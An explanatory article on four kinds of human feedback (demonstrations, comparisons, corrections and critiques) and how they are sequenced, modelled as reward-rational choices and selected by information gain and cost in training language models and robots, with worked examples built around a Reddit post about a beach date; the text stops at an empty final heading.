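# Sequencing demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and critiques across a training pipeline

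## Four kinds of human feedback and the training stages that use them

In machine learning, human feedback is information people give an AI system about how they want it to behave. Developers rely on it because people can often recognise or demonstrate good behaviour without being able to define it. For example, most readers can write a passable summary or pick the better of two, though nobody has a formula for a good one. Much of the theory comes from work on robots, but most of the human effort now goes into language models, the text-producing systems behind chat assistants. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means asking people which of two answers they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, to include corrections, ratings and comments in plain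 language.

Most human feedback takes the form of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or critiques. These take different amounts of an annotator's time and reveal different things about what the annotator wants. Some are useful only once the system produces something worth looking at. A developer with a fixed annotation budget therefore has to choose which kinds to collect and when.

### The four kinds in one task

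Researchers have collected all four kinds of feedback for summarization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle for half an hour to the beach, and he doesn't know what to bring.

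A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour that a person produces from scratch. Here, the annotator reads the post and writes a summary. The young man's own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", which is short, vivid and a little misleading about the relationship. Demonstrations written for the purpose tend to be better. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, paid annotators to write ideal summaries of Reddit posts, and evaluators preferred these to the posters' own 72% of the time. Neither kind of demonstration depends on the system's output, so people can write them before any usable system exists, and they still apply when the system changes.

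For a comparison, the annotator sees the post with two or more summaries and picks the best. In the Reddit study, a model trained only on demonstrations wrote a summary of the beach post that mentioned a date with a girl met a few days ago and asked what to bring. The summary from a model also trained on comparisons added that this was a first ever date and that they would cycle. An annotator's choice between those two would provide at most one bit of information, without the reason for the choice. Comparisons need existing outputs, though not necessarily the current system's. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current model, the initial model, the Reddit posters and various baselines.

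A correction is a change a person makes to a system's output. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), Liu, Deb and colleagues showed annotators a news article with a model's summary of it and asked them to fix the summary's factual errors with as few changes as possible. One article reported the BBC's denial that it had faked a scene of an iguana escaping from snakes. The model's summary placed the scene in *Planet Earth II*, a series the article never names. The annotator deleted the series name and changed nothing else.

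These edits stay close to the original text. On ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, the edited summaries scored 76 against the system's originals but only 40 against the reference summaries that came with the articles. This is partly because the editors were asked to make minimal changes. Still, a different model would have made different mistakes and received different edits, so a correction depends heavily on the system's current behavior.

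A critique states what is wrong or right in an output, usually in words. The annotator sees the same things as for a correction but produces a remark. Here the remark was that the source text does not mention *Planet Earth II*. The series name happens to be correct, and the deletion alone does not show why the annotator removed it. A reader might guess that the claim was false or that the summary was too long. The critique gives the standard the annotator applied, that a summary may contain only what its article supports. Like a correction, a critique concerns one output and loses much of its use once the system stops making that mistake.

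*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions, two of which are enough to separate these four kinds. Intent is whether the feedback evaluates what the system did or instructs it what to do. Relation is whether the feedback addresses a single output or compares one output with another.

| | Concerns one output | Sets outputs against each other |
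|---|---|---|
| Evaluates | Critique | Comparison |
| Instructs | Demonstration | Correction |

The critique cell fits least well, because Metz and colleagues use "critique" for a good-or-bad mark or a score, whereas critiques in words often contain instructions too. The iguana annotator, for example, also wrote an instruction to remove the information about the series. That instruction is somewhere between a critique and a correction.

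A third dimension that matters for timing is whether the feedback concerns something the person has observed or something hypothetical. Of the four kinds, only demonstrations are hypothetical. Metz and colleagues treat observed feedback as falling within the range of outputs that the current system produces, while hypothetical feedback may fall outside it. This distinction does not quite fit comparisons, because Stiennon and colleagues included human-written summaries in some of their pairs.

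### From text prediction to deployment

A language model starts with pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this in *Olmo 3*, a family of models for which they published every stage of the work. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but a summary is only one of many plausible continuations of a Reddit post. The boundary between pretraining and the next stage, fine-tuning, has blurred somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a middle phase of training, before any fine-tuning.

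Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce demonstrations. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

L(π) = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt (here, the post), y is the demonstrated response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that response. The letter π stands for the policy, the system's rule for choosing outputs, which for a language model is the model itself. E is an average over all the demonstrations. A demonstration to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6 to the average, and one at 0.5 contributes 0.7, so training pushes hardest where the model finds the human's text surprising. Stiennon and colleagues point out a weakness in this: the loss does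 not separate important errors, such as invented facts, from the harmless choice of a synonym.

Comparisons can make that separation, because an annotator will usually reject the invented fact and shrug at the synonym. Training a model on them, which goes by the name of preference tuning, requires an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

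P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x. The reward function r scores each response by how much the person wants it, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Two summaries with equal rewards split the vote evenly. A lead of one unit gives the better summary a 73% chance, and a lead of two units 88%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. (The formula is a special case of a broader model of human choice, which also covers demonstrations and corrections.)

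Developers can get from comparisons to a better model by two routes. The older one first trains a reward model, a network that estimates r, by making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. Reinforcement learning follows: the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the ones with high scores. The full objective is to maximise

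E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π₀ is the model as SFT left it, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's outputs have drifted from it, and λ sets the price of drifting. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the summaries similar to those that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve some trust.

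Direct preference optimization (DPO), the second route, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ). Solving for the reward gives r = λ log( π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss written in terms of the language model alone:

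L(π) = −E[ log σ( λ log( π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x) ) − λ log( π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x) ) ) ]

Here y₁ is the response that the person preferred and y₂ the one they rejected. When training begins, π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, and each pair contributes 0.693. Suppose the model then becomes twice as likely to write the preferred summary and half as likely to write the rejected one. With λ at 0.1, the pair's contribution falls to 0.626. (Rafailov and colleagues write β where λ stands here. Work on reward learning also uses β for something else, the reliability of a person's choices.)

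DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning trains on new outputs drawn from the model as it changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning for that reason, with an existing public reward model so that the stage needs no new human labels. Some developers use no human judge at this stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which removes the risk of a noisy reward model. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, says roughly that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgement.

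Developers generally convert corrections and critiques into data that the existing losses accept, because neither has its own stage in this pipeline. An edited summary can serve as a demonstration, or as the preferred version in a comparison with the original. Scheurer and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries based on people's critiques, then used the best rewrites for supervised fine-tuning.

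After deployment, users also give feedback, mostly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Metz and colleagues warn against treating these ratings like those from paid annotators, because users usually volunteer a rating only when a response is very good or very bad.

SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning, but there are exceptions. Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning from the base model, without SFT. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes SFT after reinforcement learning for three of them. The demonstrations in that case came largely from other language models, so the example provides little evidence about when to collect demonstrations from people.

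### Order and amount

Sequencing is the order in which a pipeline uses different kinds of feedback, such as whether demonstrations should precede comparisons or when annotators should begin to edit outputs. Allocation is how much of each kind to buy. Wang and colleagues study allocation with the order fixed. In their experiments, SFT always precedes the preference or reinforcement learning stage, and only the allocation ratio varies, which is the share of the annotation budget that goes to demonstrations. With 10,000 examples to buy, a ratio of 0.25 means 2,500 demonstrations followed by 7,500 comparisons. Only SFT remains at a ratio of 1, and only the second stage remains at 0, so there is no order to choose at either extreme.

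The two questions also interact at ordinary ratios, because early feedback changes which outputs people can later compare, correct or criticise. In the Reddit study, the SFT model generated summaries for the first comparisons and was the starting point for both the reward model and the final policy. If its summaries of the beach post never include the bicycles, no number of comparisons between them can show whether the bicycles belong there, because the summaries don't differ on that point. A few more demonstrations might bring the bicycles in, and so might a critique. Of the critiques that Scheurer and colleagues collected, 77% concerned coverage, meaning how well the summary captured the post's important content.

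The number of corrections that annotators produce also depends on the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found errors in 71% of the summaries their annotators checked, so most checks yielded an edit. The same number of checks would yield fewer edits with a more accurate model.

Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly. Too few demonstrations leave a weak model that the later stage cannot effectively improve, and too many leave little money for that stage.

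Results from Scheurer and colleagues suggest how much the source of the outputs can matter. They trained the same reward model once on 5,000 of their own comparisons and once on 90,000 from the earlier Reddit study, then tested how often each version predicted their annotators' choices. The small set gave 73.4% accuracy and the large one 68.6%. On the earlier study's test data, the small set gave 61.9% and the large one 69.3%. The two projects differed in both their annotators and the models that wrote the summaries, so the results don't isolate the effect of either. Still, it is risky to treat comparisons as interchangeable regardless of who made them or what they compared.

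Rafailov and colleagues face a version of this problem when they reuse public comparisons generated by someone else's model. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune their own on the preferred responses, then run DPO on the pairs. The preferred responses thus also serve as demonstrations, and a developer who has only comparisons still begins with an imitation stage.

Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in rounds. They sent a large batch to their annotators, retrained on everything collected so far, and could then draw the next batch from the improved model. A developer who works this way doesn't have to fix the whole split in advance and can look at what the current model gets wrong before paying for the next batch.

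## Modelling feedback as a choice that reveals a goal

Developers store demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and critiques in different formats and train on them in different ways. Putting them on one scale helps developers decide which is worth paying for. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed such a scale for robots in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat any piece of feedback as something the person chose over other feedback they could have given. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot was probably about to do something they would dislike.

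The model needs a choice set C, which holds the options the person had, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to behaviour of the system. Grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, and nobody can look up the reward of a shove or a sentence. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp( β · r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β · r(ψ(c′)) )

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow their reward function r. If an option could lead to several behaviours, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)). With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

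To learn from the choice, the developer applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the probability assigned to each candidate reward function before the feedback, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. The update raises the probability of candidates that made the person's choice likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

### Where the exponential comes from

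People rarely find the very best option. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that they settle for one that is good enough, and Jeon and colleagues turn this into a statement about averages: the person's expected reward equals the best available reward minus some shortfall ε. Many patterns of choice would fit. Jeon's team takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out probabilities, because any other would add an assumption about the person. The problem is to maximise

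−Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) = 1 and Σ p(c) · r(ψ(c)) = max r − ε

The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, α for the first and β for the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero. This gives −log p(c) − 1 + α + β · r(ψ(c)) = 0, so p(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), as in the formula above.

The shortfall ε determines β. As ε approaches zero, β goes to infinity and the person always picks the best option. If the person does no better than picking at random, β is zero. A still larger shortfall makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to choose what they want least.

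This derivation makes the exponential a modest assumption, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model can fully capture how preferences produce behaviour. They derive exactly how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Metz and colleagues also note that a single true reward function r might not exist where people judge by taste and inconsistently.

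### The four kinds as choices

For a comparison, the choice set is the two outputs on the screen, and grounding maps each output to itself. The developer supplied both outputs, so there is little to guess about which options the person was choosing between.

For a demonstration, the choice set is everything the person could have produced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token summaries, each with its own term in the sum. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, consider this a serious practical obstacle. They instead rank each demonstration above the behaviour that the system has produced, so the sum covers only observed behaviour. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, break the demonstration into steps and apply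 the formula to each action. For text, this would mean one choice among 50,000 tokens at a time, but the developer would then have to estimate how good the finished summary could still be after each possible token.

The large choice set also makes demonstrations informative. When β is very large, a comparison shows only that the chosen output is at least as good as the rejected one, while a demonstration shows that the person's output is at least as good as every alternative. Larian and colleagues simulated five queries of each kind in a small environment, and demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions. With unlimited queries, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations did, because a comparison can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, whereas an ideal demonstrator shows only the best.

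For a correction, Jeon and colleagues imagine a person pushing a robot arm as it moves. The choice set is every push the person could have given at that moment. Grounding spreads the push along the arm's path, so that the new path passes through the pushed point, keeps its start and end, and otherwise changes smoothly. For text, the equivalent choice set is a set of nearby edits. The annotator who removed *Planet Earth II* from the iguana summary could also have replaced the name, cut the whole sentence or left it alone.

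Researchers disagree on how large this set should be. Larian and colleagues allow two options, the corrected behaviour and the original, which makes a correction a kind of comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) allows a change to any behaviour. The size of the set affects what a developer can infer. With two options, the iguana edit might just mean that the annotator likes shorter summaries. But if cutting the sentence was also an option, the annotator passed up a shorter summary, which makes that explanation less likely.

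For a critique, the choice set is the remarks the person might have made. Jeon and colleagues map a remark to all the behaviour consistent with it and average the reward over that behaviour. The remark that the article never mentions *Planet Earth II* would map to summaries without the series name. The annotator could have complained about length instead, so length probably mattered less. Listeners routinely make this kind of inference. A robot that never moves would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

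Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) train on this inference in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. If a person tells a robot to move farther from the stove, their method treats the improved movement as better than the original, and also as better than the movements that would have followed from remarks the person could have made but didn't. Study participants rated the method 23.9% higher than learning from comparisons. That result is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the unspoken remarks contributed.

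Some critiques are hard to ground in behaviour. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and the other sent advice. "Good job" refers to what the learner just did, and "Top left would have been better" refers to something else the learner could have done. But "I think Yellow is bad" describes the reward function directly. The researchers linked such remarks to the feature they named and estimated its value from how positive or negative the wording was.

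### A worked example with three goals

Suppose an annotator is summarizing the Reddit post about the beach date, and the developer thinks the annotator has one of three goals: coverage (including the important details), brevity (using few words), or voice (keeping the young man's nervous tone). The developer starts by giving each goal a probability of one third. The table lists six invented summaries and their rewards under each goal, on a scale from 0 to 3.

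| Summary | Coverage | Brevity | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. I'm 20 and cycling half an hour to the beach for my first ever date, with a girl I met at a festival. What should I bring? | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B. Cycling to the beach for my first date. What should I bring? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C. What to bring on a beach date? | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| D. First date ever, half an hour by bike to the beach, and I am completely terrified. Please help me! | 2 | 1 | 3 |
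| E. Beach date. Terrified. Help! | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| F. A man is writing to ask other people whether they might have any advice for him about a date that he has coming up soon. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose β is 1 and the annotator's demonstration is summary A. If the goal is coverage, the numerator is e³, or 20.1, and the sum over all six summaries is 41.3, so the probability of writing A is 0.486. If the goal is brevity, the probability is 1/52.3, or 0.019, and if it is voice, 2.72/34.9, or 0.078. The three goals were equally likely at the start, so the developer only has to rescale these probabilities to add up to one. The probability that the goal is coverage rises to 83.4%.

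Suppose the developer had asked for a comparison between A and D instead, and the annotator picked A. Coverage favours A by one point, so the probability of this choice under coverage is 0.731. Brevity favours D by one point, which gives 0.269, and voice favours D by two, which gives 0.119. After rescaling these values to sum to one, the probability that the goal is coverage is 65.3%.

| Belief (%) | Coverage | Brevity | Voice |
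|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| After the demonstration of A | 83.4 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| After the choice of A over D | 65.3 | 24.0 | 10.7 |
| After both | 96.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The demonstration was worth more here, but partly by luck. If the annotator had written B, which does fairly well on both coverage and brevity, coverage would have risen only to 44.9%. The developer has to choose a question before knowing the answer, so the fair way to judge a question is to average over its possible answers.

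The result also depends on β. At β = 1, an annotator who wants coverage picks summaries that fall 0.69 points short of the best one on average, compared with 1.5 points for random picking. At β = 2, the shortfall is 0.27, and the same demonstration of A would raise the probability that the annotator wants coverage to 97.9%. A developer who overestimates β will therefore tend to read too much into each answer.

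### Combining kinds of feedback

The last row of the table comes from multiplying the probabilities of the two pieces of feedback under each goal. In general, for feedback c₁ to cₙ of any kinds,

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each piece of feedback has its own choice set, grounding and β. The rule assumes conditional independence, meaning that one piece of feedback would not help someone who already knew the goal predict another. The assumption fails if an annotator misreads the post and bases several judgements on the misreading. It also fails when two pieces of feedback express the same judgement, as with the iguana annotator's deletion and the remark that explained it. In the example, counting the choice of A over D twice would raise coverage from 65.3% to 86.1%, although the annotator has given no new information.

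Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, an ideal learner with a fixed set of feedback would reach the same belief whether it used the demonstrations or the comparisons first. The order of collection still matters, because early answers affect which questions are worth asking next and which outputs the system can offer for people to judge.

Real training falls short of this ideal. Brown and colleagues warn that a system trained on demonstrations and then on comparisons may lose information that only the demonstrations contained. Their method uses both throughout training, and it beat the two-stage approach in all four of their simulated tasks. However, it also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the two-stage approach couldn't use, so the test slightly favoured their method.

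Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use the multiplication rule to learn jointly from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, without hand-set weights for each kind. They compare this with training a separate reward model on each kind and averaging the results. In a grid task with a cliff, joint training scored 100, the same as training on the true reward, while averaging scored 54.9. Some of the benefit of combining kinds came from having more feedback. When the total amount of feedback was held fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid tasks, but mixtures did at least as well in the continuous-control tasks.

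Baur and colleagues simulated all of this feedback, so they could also test what happens when the model of the person is wrong. The combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons were noisier than the model assumed, but only 38% to 50% when demonstrations were. The other kinds of feedback could not make up for demonstrations that the learner weighted too heavily.

### When the assumed options are wrong

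Nobody observes the choice set for a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues accept this drawback so that people can search over more options than anyone could list. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

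The same thing can easily happen in annotation. Suppose the form for the beach post rejects summaries of fewer than 20 words. Only A and F are long enough, so the annotator who wrote A could choose only between those two. With the correct choice set, coverage has a probability of 43.6% and voice 33.5%. A developer who forgets the rule and assumes all six options were available will put coverage at 83.4%. The annotator might well have preferred D, but the developer has counted the fact that they didn't write it as evidence against voice.

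Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds, where a robot had to weigh reaching a goal, worth 2 points, against crossing lava and spending time. They measured regret, the reward lost by learning from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Average regret differed greatly between types of error, but median regret was zero for every type because the robot's belief often didn't shift enough to change its plan.

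Some errors about the choice set cancel out on average. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration from either of two choice sets, and the robot assumes one when the other is correct. Swapping which set is assumed and which is correct turns any loss into an equal gain, so if both cases are equally likely, expected regret is zero. Annotation projects probably can't rely on this. Their errors are likely to lean one way, because it is easier to overlook a constraint on annotators than to invent one.

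The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option had been available and also left out options that the person had. Mean regret was then 2.06, with one case reaching 24.7. When the robot's assumed set included all the person's options, mean regret was 0.23, even though the person still couldn't choose the best option. In one bad case, the person had two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained only shorter routes with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long trip through plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth.

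For this reason Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set. This seems right as a default, but the 20-word rule shows that it can still mislead. The effect on confidence is also hard to predict. Assuming extra options made the developer overconfident in the beach example but more often left the robot underconfident in the grid worlds. Developers who know about a word limit, a deadline or a style guide can build it into the choice set. Comparisons avoid most of the problem, although an annotator who skims one of the two summaries is in much the same position as the peanut shopper.

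### The choice of which feedback to give

So far, the developer has decided what kind of feedback to request. Often the person decides. A chatbot user who dislikes an answer can click thumbs-down, rewrite the answer or explain the problem. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and model it with the same formula, one level up:

P(kind i | r) = exp( β₀ · Vᵢ ) / Σ exp( β₀ · Vⱼ )

Vᵢ is the average reward of the behaviour the person would bring about by using kind i. The sum is over all available kinds, and β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the most effective one. Multiplying the probability of choosing kind i by the probability of the particular edit or remark gives the probability of the feedback as a whole.

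Jeon's team tested the idea with a simulated person who watches a robot cross a grid containing lava. The person can correct the robot's route or stop it where it is by switching it off. In one layout every possible correction leads through lava, so the person switches the robot off. A learner that takes the possible corrections into account becomes more confident that lava is bad. In another layout the person corrects the route when they could have stopped the robot, so the learner can infer that reaching the goal matters. Using the meta-choice reduced regret in new layouts, and the advantage grew with β₀.

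Assuming that a person chose the kind of feedback deliberately can also backfire. When the simulated person picked at random, a learner that made this assumption ended up with a distorted belief and high regret. If the person was at least moderately deliberate, getting the exact value of β₀ wrong did little damage. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between kinds of feedback. They also note that people may consider their own effort. A thumbs-down takes one click, so a user may choose it over an edit because they are busy.

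Some evidence suggests that people choose their type of feedback deliberately. In the shape-collecting game, Sumers and colleagues found that teachers began by describing which features were good and moved to praise and criticism as the learners improved. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) then tested the choice directly in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They asked 99 people to act as mushroom-foraging guides, who could either tell a tourist which mushroom to pick or describe the value of a feature, such as a colour. The guides favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to other patches alone. All but three guides used both instructions and descriptions.

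The researchers then built a learner that used the type of advice to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking. It earned slightly more reward in future patches (0.94) than a learner given the true number of patches (0.93), and clearly more than one that took the advice literally. The kind of feedback mainly revealed how widely the advice should apply. Similarly, an annotator who chose to write a general rule about summaries instead of fixing one summary probably meant the rule to cover later summaries too.

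## Choosing the next question by information and cost

A developer can judge a question before asking it by averaging over its possible answers. The average can measure either how much the developer would learn or how much the system's behaviour would improve.

### Information and its value

Expected information gain is the average fall in uncertainty about the reward function. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. In the beach-date example, the three goals are equally likely, so the developer starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. That falls by 0.82 bits if the annotator writes A, but by only 0.08 bits if they write B. The average fall across all six summaries, weighted by how likely the annotator is to write each one, is 0.475 bits.

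The value of information is how much better the developer can expect the final decision to be because someone answered the question. The decision analyst Ronald Howard formalised the idea in the 1960s:

VoI(q) = E[ max U(a | answer) ] − max U(a)

Here U(a) is the expected reward of decision a under the developer's current belief, U(a | answer) is its expected reward after the answer, and each maximum runs over the available decisions. In the example, the decision could be which of the six summaries the system should write.

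A question can provide information and still have no value if no answer would change what the system should write. Suppose the annotator has already written A, so the developer gives coverage a probability of 83.4% and would have the system write A. Asking the annotator to choose between D and E would provide 0.038 bits on average, because a choice of E is weak evidence for brevity. But A would remain the best summary to write whichever one the annotator picked.

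The two measures can also rank questions differently. This table goes back to the start, when the three goals are equally likely:

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (points of reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | 0.475 | 0.501 |
| A or C? | 0.444 | 0.506 |
| D or E? | 0.262 | 0.408 |
| A or D? | 0.217 | 0.179 |

A demonstration would give the developer the most information, but a choice between A and C has very slightly more value. Some of what a demonstration reveals doesn't affect what the system should do, because E is the best summary for it to write whether the annotator writes B, C or E. The two measures diverge more in the last two rows. A choice between D and E is worth more than twice as much as a choice between A and D, though it brings only about a fifth more information. D and E start out tied as the best summaries, so a choice between them bears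 directly on what the system should do.

The developer can calculate a question's value only for a known set of decisions, but a reward model usually goes on to score huge numbers of outputs for prompts that nobody has written yet. Information gain is a reasonable substitute in that case, although it counts information that will never matter just as fully as information that will.

### Why easy questions reveal more

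An equivalent formula for information gain looks at the answer instead of the goal:

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | r) ]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about how the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable their answer would be to someone who knew their reward function, averaged over the reward functions they might have. A good question is therefore one that the person finds easy to answer but whose answer the learner can't predict.

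The choice between A and C works well for this reason. An annotator who wants coverage picks A 88% of the time, one who wants voice 73%, and one who wants brevity 5%. The developer can barely predict the choice, with 0.99 bits of uncertainty, but the annotator's own uncertainty averages only 0.55 bits, so the information gain is 0.44 bits. For the choice between A and D, the annotator's uncertainty rises to 0.74 bits because the summaries are only one point apart under two of the three goals.

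*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but a person couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

An older rule called volume removal runs into exactly this problem. After an answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate reward function by how likely that candidate made the answer, but doesn't rescale the results to add up to one. The best question is the one that removes the most probability on average, which works out as

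volume removed = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

where P(answer) is the learner's prediction. This is largest when all the answers look equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options reaches the maximum. If the developer shows the annotator two copies of summary A, each answer halves the probability of every goal, so the score is 0.5. The choice between A and C scores 0.494. Volume removal would therefore pick the two copies, even though halving all three goals leaves the developer's belief exactly where it was. Under information gain, the learner's uncertainty and the person's are both one bit for the two copies, so the question scores zero.

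Bıyık and colleagues also tested the rules with people, recruiting 15 participants for simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 for a task with a physical robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

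A question can be easy to answer and still confuse the person about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that informative questions can seem arbitrary or misleading to the people answering them. A robot that already knows roughly what its owner wants may show two odd movements to settle one remaining detail, and the owner may conclude that it has learned nothing. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the person answers each question on its merits and draws no conclusions about the learner.

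### Choosing a kind of feedback and counting its cost

Jeon and colleagues note that, with their choice model, a learner can use the same rule to choose the kind of feedback as well as the question. The learner calculates the gain from the best question of each kind and asks the one with the highest. They tested active selection in grid worlds with demonstrations and comparisons, but used a rule closer to volume removal and a simulated person who never made mistakes. A learner that could use both kinds reached lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and did so with fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

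In the beach example, the demonstration has the highest gain, but writing a summary takes longer than choosing between two. One way to account for this is to divide each gain by its cost. The demonstration is then the better choice only if it costs less than 1.07 times as much as the comparison between A and C, and few annotators could write a summary that quickly. This threshold depends on which outputs the developer has available to show. If the current system can produce only A and D, the threshold rises to 2.18.

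The other way is to subtract the cost, as Bıyık and colleagues do, and choose the question with the largest remainder:

max [ gain(q) − c(q) ]

Subtracting annotation time from information requires the developer to decide how many bits a minute is worth. Suppose a demonstration takes five minutes and the comparison between A and C takes one. The demonstration yields 0.03 bits more but takes four minutes longer, so it is the better choice if the developer values a minute at less than 0.0075 bits. Above that value, the comparison is better. Dividing information by time would favour the comparison whatever value the developer chose, because it yields 0.444 bits per minute and the demonstration yields 0.095.

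Dividing information by cost seems more suitable for a fixed budget, because time saved on one question can be used for another. Asking two annotators to choose between A and C would yield 0.675 bits, more than one demonstration would, if their errors are independent. But the second answer adds only 0.23 bits, so a developer can't calculate the total gain by multiplying the gain from one comparison by the number the budget allows. Subtracting cost suits a developer who could always buy more annotation and wants to know whether it is worth it. Subtraction works most naturally with the value of information, where benefits and costs can both be measured in money.

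Subtracting cost from expected information also gives a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues say to stop when even the best remaining question costs more than the information it is expected to bring. In the example, after the annotator has written A and chosen A over D, 0.27 bits of uncertainty remain, so no question can bring more than that. If the cheapest question costs the equivalent of 0.3 bits, the developer should stop, even though there is still a 4% chance that coverage isn't the goal.

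In four simulated tasks, the rule stopped close to the best point, but Bıyık and colleagues had tuned the constant in their cost function on 100 simulated users before testing it on 100 others. A developer with real annotators has to find another way to decide how heavily to weigh cost against information, and the stopping point depends directly on that choice. The developer may also leave things out of the cost function, such as delays between questions. In a separate study of the same framework, which used volume removal, several participants complained about waiting around 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question.

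### Robots that choose how to ask

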